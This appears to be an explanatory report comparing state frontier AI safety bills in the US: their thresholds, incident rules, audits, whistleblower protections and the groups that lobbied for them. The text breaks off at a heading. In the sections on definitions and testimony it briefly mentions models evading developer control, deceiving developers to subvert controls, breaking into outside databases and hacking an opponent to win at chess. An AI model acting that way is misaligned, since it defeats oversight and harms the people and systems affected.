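# Frontier AI safety bills in US states beyond California and New York

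## What a frontier AI safety bill is, and the two laws other states started from

A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed law regulating companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It typically requires them to publish how they assess and reduce the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage, and often to notify a state authority of certain dangerous events. California enacted the first such law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed that December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois became the third state in July 2026 with SB 315. Legislators in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also introduced bills on catastrophic risk, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, a survey for the privacy association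 IAPP.

### Which developers the bills cover

Many of these bills reuse definitions from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

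Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

Computing power is a crude stand-in for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to favour tests that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. The revenue test is meant to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

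The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The European Union puts its heaviest duties on models of at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds, and inferred that only xAI and OpenAI would fall under the California definition. That inference looks too narrow, although the number of companies is small either way. New York opened a registration portal for large frontier developers in November 2026, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the companies that must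 use it.

A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it left the matter to future legislation.

### The harms in question

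Catastrophic risk has a narrow legal meaning. In California it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
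- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that a person could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm, however serious the case.

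The likelihood of such events is disputed. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, treats the likelihood and timing of the worst risks as uncertain. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says that formerly hypothetical risks have become documented concerns. Its examples, in which models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, are security breaches rather than mass-casualty events.

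### The California template

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) recounts that SB 1047 would have made developers liable for critical harms, required them to build in a full shutdown capability, and obliged cloud providers to monitor customers who train models. SB 53, also Wiener's bill, contains none of these provisions. It relies on disclosure and leaves companies to design their own precautions.

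The central duty of a large frontier developer is to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The company chooses the thresholds and mitigations, but it violates state law if it breaks its own framework. It must review the framework every year. It may weaken its commitments, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

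Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Leading companies published much of this before the law, though not consistently. A less familiar requirement is to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models in internal use, by default every three months.

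Developers must report safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and tampering with model weights or loss of control of a model where someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Only this last category clearly applies before anyone is harmed. A break-in by a model to another company's database could go unreported if nobody was injured, which may be why Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

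The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

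Only the attorney general can enforce the safety duties. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the lowest annual revenue at which a company counts as large. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

The template does not require an independent audit. According to CSIS, a requirement to hire a third-party evaluator was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed before the final text. Illinois later required audits in its own law. California may still add to its requirements. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state released recommendations for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

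### How New York came to match California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, and the two texts differed considerably. The New York bill applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training, and would have barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Phillips-Robins and Singer found no such ban in the California bill or in a similar Michigan bill.

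Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a replacement through a procedure unique to New York, called a chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes afterwards. No rule compels the legislature to keep the promise, but no legislature has broken it, according to *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* (2025), an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

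The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the first text entirely. Its definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk repeat California's almost word for word, and so does most of the list of subjects for the safety framework. The deployment ban is gone. The main remaining differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
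|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred |
| Receiving authority | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
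| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement every two years and a share of the office's costs |

The New York office may also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the two regimes could diverge again without a new statute. New York's legislators first chose a different design, then aligned it with California's in a bargain with their governor. The match is therefore stronger evidence of California's influence than of two legislatures independently reaching the same answer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom's signing statement described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states.

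### A small part of state AI law

Most state AI bills concern particular uses of AI and harms that can befall one person at a time, whereas a frontier bill concerns the developer of the underlying model and harm on a very large scale. Chatbot laws, for example, require operators to warn users that they are not talking to a human and to deal with risks such as self-harm. Bills on automated decisions, including those made by hiring algorithms, often give the affected person a right to appeal to a human reviewer. Deepfake laws restrict making and spreading fabricated images, audio or video.

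Frontier safety laws are a small share of the AI laws that states pass. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, of which 67 dealt with deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. The frontier laws of California and New York were two of the 144, a little over 1 per cent. Trackers disagree on what counts as an AI law. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, put the 2025 total at 159, which hardly changes the proportion.

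In 2026 chatbots became the most common subject of state AI bills. Brennen counted 109 new AI laws and more than 100 chatbot bills by 1 July, with 14 of the chatbot bills enacted. On frontier models, he found a narrow Connecticut provision on whistleblowers and the Illinois bill, which was still awaiting signature. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes frontier bills as "only a handful of bills each session". With so few, one enactment or veto substantially changes the overall record, and totals for all AI legislation are a poor guide to frontier bills.

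### How a state bill passes or dies

A legislator introduces a bill in one chamber, whose leaders send it to a committee. The committee may hold a hearing, amend the bill, send it to the full chamber for a floor vote or simply leave it alone. If it passes on the floor, the second chamber repeats the process, and if that chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes before the governor signs or vetoes. (Nebraska has only one chamber.)

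SB 53 went through all of these stages. It was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and passed the Assembly on 12 September, according to the legislative record in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener added the main transparency duties in July, after the first Senate vote, so the Senate had to vote again on a substantially different bill. It agreed by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. An early vote on a bill may therefore be weak evidence of support for its final contents.

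Far more bills die than pass, many without a recorded vote against them because the session ends first. Forty-six legislatures were due to meet in 2026; those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only every other year, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) explains. Most had finished by July. States differ on whether an unfinished bill carries over to the next year. According to MultiState's count, as preserved on Longterm Wiki, 44 legislatures entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, of which 23 allowed bills to carry over from 2025 and 21 did not. At the end of the two years, sponsors generally have to start again with a new bill. A dead bill may have met determined opposition or may only have run out of time, so its failure alone doesn't show how much opposition it faced.

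### What federal preemption means

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can displace an enacted state law. This is called federal preemption. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with federal law. SB 53 similarly displaces city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, if those rules were adopted on or after 1 January 2025.

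Under floor preemption, a federal law displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. It would be harder to decide which law is more protective if one state required audits and another required faster reports.

The state laws allow for federal action. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and its incident-reporting section lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes comparable arrangements in New York and Illinois. No such federal statute exists yet. The main attempts to override state AI laws, including President Trump's executive order of December 2025, have come from the executive branch, as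 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

As of early December 2026, California's law is in force, and New York's and most of Illinois's are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has enacted nothing that displaces them. The evidence on whether more states will follow comes from the bills' texts and drafting history, legislative records, the failure of Utah's bill and the passage of Illinois's, and the actions of the companies and the federal government.

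## What the bill texts show: three families of bills

The frontier bills that legislators introduced outside California and New York fall into three families, according to the earlier text they resemble and what they add to it:

- Michigan's HB 4668 resembles the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. It selects developers by what they spend on computing and requires a yearly independent audit.
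- Massachusetts's S.2630 is a near copy of SB 53, as are two unsuccessful Illinois bills, SB 3312 and HB 4799.
- Utah's HB 286, Nebraska's LB 1083 and Tennessee's HB 1898 take over most of the California template and join to it a plan for protecting children from chatbots. Two more unsuccessful Illinois bills, SB 3261 and HB 4705, do the same.

SB 315, the bill Illinois enacted, combines much of the California template with a mandatory audit, so it falls between the first two families.

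### Michigan's spending test and yearly audit

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) on 24 June 2025, the month New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) describes the two measures as similar. The Michigan bill defines a large developer as one that has built a foundation model using at least $5 million of computing power and, in the past 12 months, has built one or more models using at least $100 million of computing power in total. The bill values computing power at US cloud prices at the time of use, so a company with its own data centres must count what it would have paid to rent the same computing power. The definition sets no threshold for revenue or the number of computing operations.

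The $5 million condition adds very little to the $100 million one. Gander Newsroom (2025) reported the two conditions as though either would bring a company under the bill, but the text requires both. A company that spent $100 million in a year could therefore escape only by building more than 20 models and keeping each below $5 million. New York's first text used the same figures differently. According to CSIS, it set $100 million for models above 10^26 operations and $5 million for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one. CSIS links the lower figure to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 at a reported cost of $6 million, and suggests that the Michigan bill and an earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, had the same target. But as written, the Michigan bill would reach the maker of a $6 million model only if that company had spent another $94 million on other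 models within the year.

Michigan's bill uses the term "critical risk" for catastrophic risk and sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Published accounts give different figures for the damage threshold. Gander Newsroom reported $100 million, and the nonpartisan House Fiscal Agency's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), gave $1 million, but the bill text reads $1,000,000,000. At $1 million, an ordinary commercial data breach could count as a catastrophe, so the error makes the bill appear to have a different purpose.

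The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, or conduct by the model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Unlike California, Michigan does not list a model's escape from human control as a separate kind of incident, but the safety framework must explain how the developer tests for it. Harm inflicted by another person counts only if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely.

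Michigan's bill would require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework covering twelve subjects, and to publish a transparency report at least every 90 days. For each type of critical risk, the report would have to assess the company's most dangerous model, released or not. California collects comparable information about internal models confidentially, whereas Michigan would have the company post it on its website, with redactions allowed for trade secrets, public safety and national security. The company would also have to keep its test records for five years, in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests.

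The audit requirement most clearly separates Michigan from the other two families. Once a year the developer must hire an outside auditor, give it access to the relevant material, and publish its report within 90 days of completion. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, whether it made false statements or improper redactions, and whether any part of the framework was too vague to test for compliance. It does not decide whether a model is safe. The check for vagueness matters because a company that writes its own rules has an incentive to write loose ones. The auditor's team must include at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models. Michigan's penalty clauses apply only to large developers, although CSIS worries that penalties on evaluators could discourage independent researchers from doing this work.

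Michigan's bill is weaker on whistleblowers. It protects contractors and unpaid advisers as well as ordinary staff, but an employee has only 90 days to sue and must prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were about to make a protected report. California requires the employer to meet that higher standard of proof instead. Michigan's fine for retaliation is at most $500, compared with $1 million for breaking the rules on frameworks and audits.

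The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene when a developer's activities present an imminent critical risk, even if the company had fully followed its framework. The Massachusetts, Utah and Nebraska bills contain no such express power. This power is much weaker than the deployment ban in New York's first text, since the attorney general would have to persuade a judge in each case.

### Massachusetts's near copy of SB 53

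A joint House and Senate committee in Massachusetts filed the text of S.2630, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, on 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill originated in an earlier petition by Senator Barry Finegold. It has the same thresholds, ten safety framework subjects, incident report deadlines and maximum penalty as the California law.

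The largest change is in who administers the law. California divides the work among three state bodies, while the Massachusetts bill would give all of it to the attorney general, who would receive the incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal risks, recommend changes to the definitions, write rules and sue violators. The office that learns of an incident could then act on it, but companies might report less candidly to an office that can fine them.

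The bill, whose title lists economic development before safety, also contains measures to promote the AI industry. It would set up a trust fund for grants to companies that develop or use AI, and a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called MassCompute.

Oddities in the text suggest the drafters adapted a statute written for another state's legal codes. The bill defines catastrophic risk twice, first for frontier models and again, in the whistleblower section, for foundation models. It also states twice that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The whistleblower section lets employees use "the hotline described in this section", but it doesn't describe one.

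### Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee add child protection

The bills in the third family regulate both catastrophic risk, in terms close to California's, and the risk that a chatbot seriously harms a child. Utah and Nebraska define a covered chatbot as a service that holds humanlike conversations, that minors are likely to use, and that has at least one million monthly users. A child safety incident occurs when such a chatbot behaves towards a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. A single victim is enough, so the bills cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

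The Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent* presents the combination as a way to cover both the most widely used chatbots and the most advanced AI systems. The combination may also have made frontier regulation easier to explain to other legislators, since chatbots were the most common subject of state AI bills in 2026.

Utah and Nebraska apply their child provisions to different companies. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) requires separate public safety and child protection plans, but only from large frontier developers, so a chatbot company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations does not need either plan. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) requires one joint plan and also covers large chatbot providers. A company qualifies as one with only $25 million in annual revenue and a covered chatbot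 available in the state, so it might use another company's model and train none itself. It would have to assess and reduce risks to children, publish summaries of its assessments, and report child safety incidents. Its maximum penalty would be $50,000 per violation instead of $1 million.

On catastrophic risk, the Utah and Nebraska bills require large frontier developers to address the same ten subjects that California does. Utah lists all ten in one section. Nebraska applies six to frontier developers alone and the other four to both frontier developers and chatbot providers. Both bills exempt universities that develop or use frontier models only for academic research. They also omit two of California's lesser duties: the annual review of the framework and the requirement that every frontier developer publish a few basic facts about a new model.

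The Utah and Nebraska bills cover more reportable incidents than California's SB 53. Under SB 53 and the Massachusetts bill, the theft of model weights is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Utah and Nebraska drop that condition and add the inadvertent release of weights. They also count a loss of control that injures nobody but demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's database against its developer's wishes, the developer would probably have to report it under either bill, even if nobody was hurt.

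Utah's bill has the strongest whistleblower remedy of the four texts. An employee who wins a suit can get back the job and recover twice the lost pay with interest, damages and legal costs, but the employer may claim its own legal costs if the suit had no reasonable basis. The bill's penalties match those in New York's amended law. Representative Doug Fiefia's substitute of 28 January 2026 kept the definitions and duties of the first version, from nine days earlier, and added an account through which penalties could fund enforcement.

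Nebraska's most unusual provision would let the attorney general change the thresholds in the bill's definitions by regulation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The attorney general would have to consider "thresholds used by other states in similar laws", along with federal and international ones. If California or New York changed its thresholds, Nebraska could follow without a new statute.

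Tennessee's HB 1898 has the same two parts. According to LegiList's *HB 1898*, it covers companies that make chatbots with at least one million monthly users, and frontier developers, with the same exemption for academic research. A research plan from the State of Tennessee (2026) describes incident reports to the attorney general and safety plans that include assessments of risks to children. *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898* (Bos, 2026), a letter of opposition from the trade association NetChoice, also lists risk disclosures before deployment and quarterly reports to the attorney general.

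That letter is dated 23 March 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists two proposed House amendments dated 25 March and a third dated 9 April. StateScoop reported that the bill had become significantly narrower after input from the White House. A description of the March text may therefore be wrong about the April text.

### The provisions compared

| | Michigan HB 4668 | Massachusetts S.2630 | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB 1083 |
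|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | One model worth $5 million in computing, and $100 million for all models in 12 months | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | At least 10^26 operations and at least $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations and at least $500 million in revenue; for child safety, a large chatbot and $25 million in revenue |
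| Covered harms | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | As Massachusetts, plus serious harm to a child | As Massachusetts, plus serious harm to a child |
| Safety framework | Twelve subjects | Ten subjects, with annual review | Ten subjects, with a separate child protection plan | Ten subjects, in a joint plan with child protection |
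| Independent audit | Every year | None | None | None |
| Incident deadline | None in the bill | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower remedy | Suit within 90 days for damages, reinstatement and back pay | Suit for court orders and legal fees | Suit for damages, reinstatement and double back pay | Suit within one year for damages, court orders and legal fees |
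| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million; $500 for retaliation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million; $50,000 for chatbot providers |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, on behalf of the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Attorney general |

The 24-hour reports go to whichever police or public safety agency is appropriate for the incident. The Massachusetts and Nebraska bills require incident reports from every frontier developer, while the Utah bill requires them only from large ones. All three would let the state accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting scheme in place of its own.

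### Definitions side by side

The resemblance extends to individual phrases. These come from the definitions of catastrophic risk and of a critical safety incident in three of the bills:

| Subject | Massachusetts | Nebraska | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" | "assistance in creating or releasing" |
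| Escape from control | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "evading control of the frontier developer or user" |
| Theft by a model | "theft by false pretense" | "theft by deception" | "theft by deception" |
| Deceptive model | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls" | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls" | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls" |

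Nebraska and Utah probably both wrote "theft by deception" because their criminal codes use that name for the offence, so that match is weak evidence of a common source. The phrase about deceptive techniques is much stronger evidence, because no earlier body of law required it and three drafting offices are unlikely to have chosen the same wording independently. Utah's omission of "expert-level" widens the definition, so any material assistance with a weapon could count, including help that a competent student might give.

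One section of Utah's bill is titled "Transfer of frontier developer obligations", but nothing in it concerns transfers. Nebraska's bill has a transfer rule, under which a buyer of all the rights in a frontier model legally becomes its developer. Most likely, both bills derive from a draft with such a rule, and Utah's drafters deleted the rule but forgot to remove the heading.

Michigan's bill also shares some of this vocabulary. Its definition of a foundation model has the same three parts as the others, the last being that the model is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Lightner introduced her bill three months before California finished SB 53, so she cannot have taken the phrase from the final law. It may come from an earlier version of the California bill or from a shared source. The texts of the families are therefore related, although their main provisions differ.

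### Three invented companies

The thresholds matter most for companies that are neither giants nor beginners. Suppose three developers, each with a chatbot that teenagers use:

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $80 million | $40 million |
| Computing operations in largest model | 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Value of computing for all models, past 12 months | $900 million | $120 million | $30 million |
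| Monthly chatbot users | 100 million | 2 million | 3 million |

Alder is the kind of company all the sponsors had in mind, and it owes the full duties under every bill. Those duties differ from one family of bills to another.

Birch's obligations depend mostly on which family of bill a state adopts. Its $120 million in computing costs would make it a large developer under Michigan's bill, so it would need the same framework, reports and yearly audit as Alder and face the same maximum fines. If it then trained nothing for a year, it would no longer qualify as a large developer, because the bill counts only the past 12 months. Under the Massachusetts bill, Birch would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish basic facts about each new model, report safety incidents and refrain from retaliating against safety staff, but it would not need a safety framework and the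 attorney general could not fine it.

Utah would require less of Birch. The company could not mislead the public about its risks or punish whistleblowers, but it would not have to write a plan or report incidents. Nebraska would require Birch to report incidents involving its frontier model. Because Birch has more than $25 million in revenue and more than a million chatbot users, it would also have to write the child safety half of the Nebraska plan.

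Cedar shows the limits of all these tests. Suppose its model, trained with a twelfth of Birch's computing, is just as good at finding software flaws or explaining how to culture a pathogen. Neither the Massachusetts nor the Utah bill would apply to it. Nebraska's would, but only for child safety. Michigan's would apply if Cedar's total spending on models reached $100 million in a year, even if no single model came near 10^26 operations. A spending test can therefore catch a developer that runs many small experiments, which a test based on the size of one model will miss. But the same capability gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve, so a fixed dollar threshold may also miss more developers over time.

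States that copy California's threshold also copy this gap. If several states enacted the same text, none of their catastrophic-risk rules would cover a company like Cedar.

### One theft under four bills

Suppose Alder discovers on 1 March that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. The theft has not injured anyone so far.

In Utah and Nebraska, Alder must report the theft by 16 March, 15 days after discovering it. If it finds that the theft poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example because the thief has threatened to use the model to attack a hospital network, it must also alert a suitable public authority within 24 hours.

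The Massachusetts bill sets no deadline for reporting a theft of model weights that injures nobody, because such a theft is not a critical safety incident under its definition. The 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that meet that definition. The duty to report would begin once the theft led to a death or an injury, when a warning would be less useful.

Michigan's bill sets no reporting deadline. Alder must state in its own framework when it will report incidents and to whom. If the framework promised a report within three days, Alder would have to report by 4 March or risk a fine of up to $1 million for failing to follow the framework. If the framework promised reports only of incidents that cause injury, Alder could wait.

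If Birch were the victim, Nebraska's reporting deadline would stay the same, but Utah's would not apply, because Utah's bill requires reports only from large frontier developers. So the two states would receive different information about the same event, even though their bills have the most similar definitions.

### What the shared wording proves

The common phrases and the leftover heading are strong evidence that the SB 53 copies and the child-protection bills descend from the same text. They do not show who wrote that text or who carried it from one state to another, since a legislator's staff, a state drafting office or an outside organisation could each copy a published California law. They are also not evidence of whether a bill will pass, because a sponsor who copies text has less to draft but still has to win votes.

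Because the bills share a source, their agreement on a threshold of 10^26 operations shows only that the source text was available and seemed acceptable to sponsors. It would be good evidence that the threshold is sound if several legislatures had each studied the problem and settled on that number. The sponsors' deliberate changes are a better guide to what each state wanted. Nebraska's bill adds a second class of company, Utah's sets larger penalties, and both cover a wider list of incidents.

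CSIS concluded that governments are converging on how to regulate frontier models but still disagree about which models and risks to regulate. It found that every law, bill and voluntary commitment it compared included a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It also suggested that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" that rapidly drew New York and Massachusetts towards the same design, and that Michigan's bill might lose its audit requirement in the same way.

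The Utah and Nebraska bills, which CSIS did not examine, also contain the four measures. That strengthens the first half of its conclusion, though by less than two independent examples would. CSIS also held that US state bills cover only the risks of weapons, serious crimes, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that every current bill measures harm in mass casualties or billions of dollars. The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills contradict this by adding risks to individual children. Some states were thus widening the scope of frontier bills while others copied California's narrow definition.

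The lock-in theory accounts well for the compute threshold and for the contents of the safety framework, where Massachusetts, Utah and Nebraska all kept California's ten subjects. It accounts poorly for the stages after publication, where the bills differ on whether a stolen model is a reportable incident, whether smaller developers must report incidents, whether an outsider checks compliance, and how large the penalties are. Illinois's SB 315 also weakens the prediction about audits, since the legislature kept a mandatory audit after SB 53 had become the template for other bills.

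A company the size of Alder could probably adapt its California framework for Massachusetts, Utah and Nebraska with few changes apart from the section on children. But its incident procedures would need separate rules for each state, and Michigan would also require an auditor.

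## Who drafted and circulated the bills

Two nonprofits, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, worked on frontier bills in several states. Both co-sponsored California's SB 53 and later lobbied in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah for the bills that combine child protection with the California template. A Secure AI Project analyst has testified that he helped develop the Nebraska bill. But no organisation or sponsor has publicly claimed to have written the text that the three states' bills share with two in Illinois, so its origin can only be inferred.

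Model legislation is bill text that an organisation prepares for legislators in several states to introduce. Some organisations publish it under their own names. The child protection bills also seem to have spread from a shared draft, but nobody has acknowledged writing it.

### Secure AI Project

At the Nebraska hearing on LB 1083 on 9 February 2026, Andrew Doris, a senior policy analyst at Secure AI Project, gave the clearest account of the group's role. He described it as a small nonprofit that helps lawmakers write policy on severe risks from advanced AI. According to the transcript in the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026), he said he worked with child safety groups, religious groups and the bill's two sponsors, Senators Storer and Bosn, "to develop LB1083". He did not make clear whether he supplied a complete draft or commented on one that the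 senators' staff had written.

Secure AI Project had already worked on SB 53, the California law that LB 1083 resembles. It co-sponsored the bill, according to a press release from Encode AI. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping the legislator write it and gather support. The California phrases in the Nebraska and Utah bills could therefore have come from people who had worked on SB 53, rather than from a drafting office that copied the published statute.

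Doris also testified in Michigan in June 2025, in favour of HB 4668. Nichols reported in Michigan Advance that Doris told the House Judiciary Committee many experts feared "a much scarier place" within a year and that the window for action was closing. Doris gave the Nebraska committee the same warning, in nearly the same words, in February 2026. Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment also spoke for the Michigan bill, citing AI models that hacked their opponent to win at chess. The bill most closely resembles New York's first RAISE Act, and neither man is reported to have claimed he drafted it.

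Secure AI Project has supported bills with different designs. Michigan's has a spending test and a yearly audit, while Nebraska's has a revenue test and no audit. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reports that a Secure AI Project representative defended the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 after an industry lobbyist said that no American company had the credentials to audit frontier models. The organisation seems to care more about getting some frontier law in each state than about making those laws uniform.

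The organisation does not disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its policy director also came from there. These careers suggest a shared outlook, but they do not show that Moskovitz funds the organisation.

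### Encode AI

Encode AI, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, presents itself as a youth organisation that works with both parties. Revanur told Politico in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The Washington Examiner found more recent grants from funders linked to Omidyar and to major Democratic donors.

When SB 53 was before the California legislature, Encode AI published a statement in which its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the bill "codifies the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies". Doris argued similarly in Michigan that the largest companies already wrote safety protocols and that the law should stop them from cutting corners as competition grew. Much of what the advocates circulated therefore turned company practice into legal duties, which may help explain why some of the companies accepted it.

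The two organisations worked closely together in the Republican states. The Washington Examiner reported, based on public records, that they hired the same Nebraska lobbying firm within days of each other in early January 2026 and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. They also registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee before the bills appeared, and ran a public campaign in Tennessee called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

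Opinion polls accompanied the bills. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* reports that the two groups commissioned a January poll in which more than 90 per cent of Utah voters supported every component of HB 286. Storer cited a poll of 500 Nebraska voters in which 85 per cent favoured requiring developers to adopt safety protocols for "critical risks and child safety". She didn't say who paid for it. These figures probably helped sponsors reassure colleagues, but a poll commissioned by a bill's supporters is weak evidence of how voters would react after hearing the case against it.

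### Where the child protection text began

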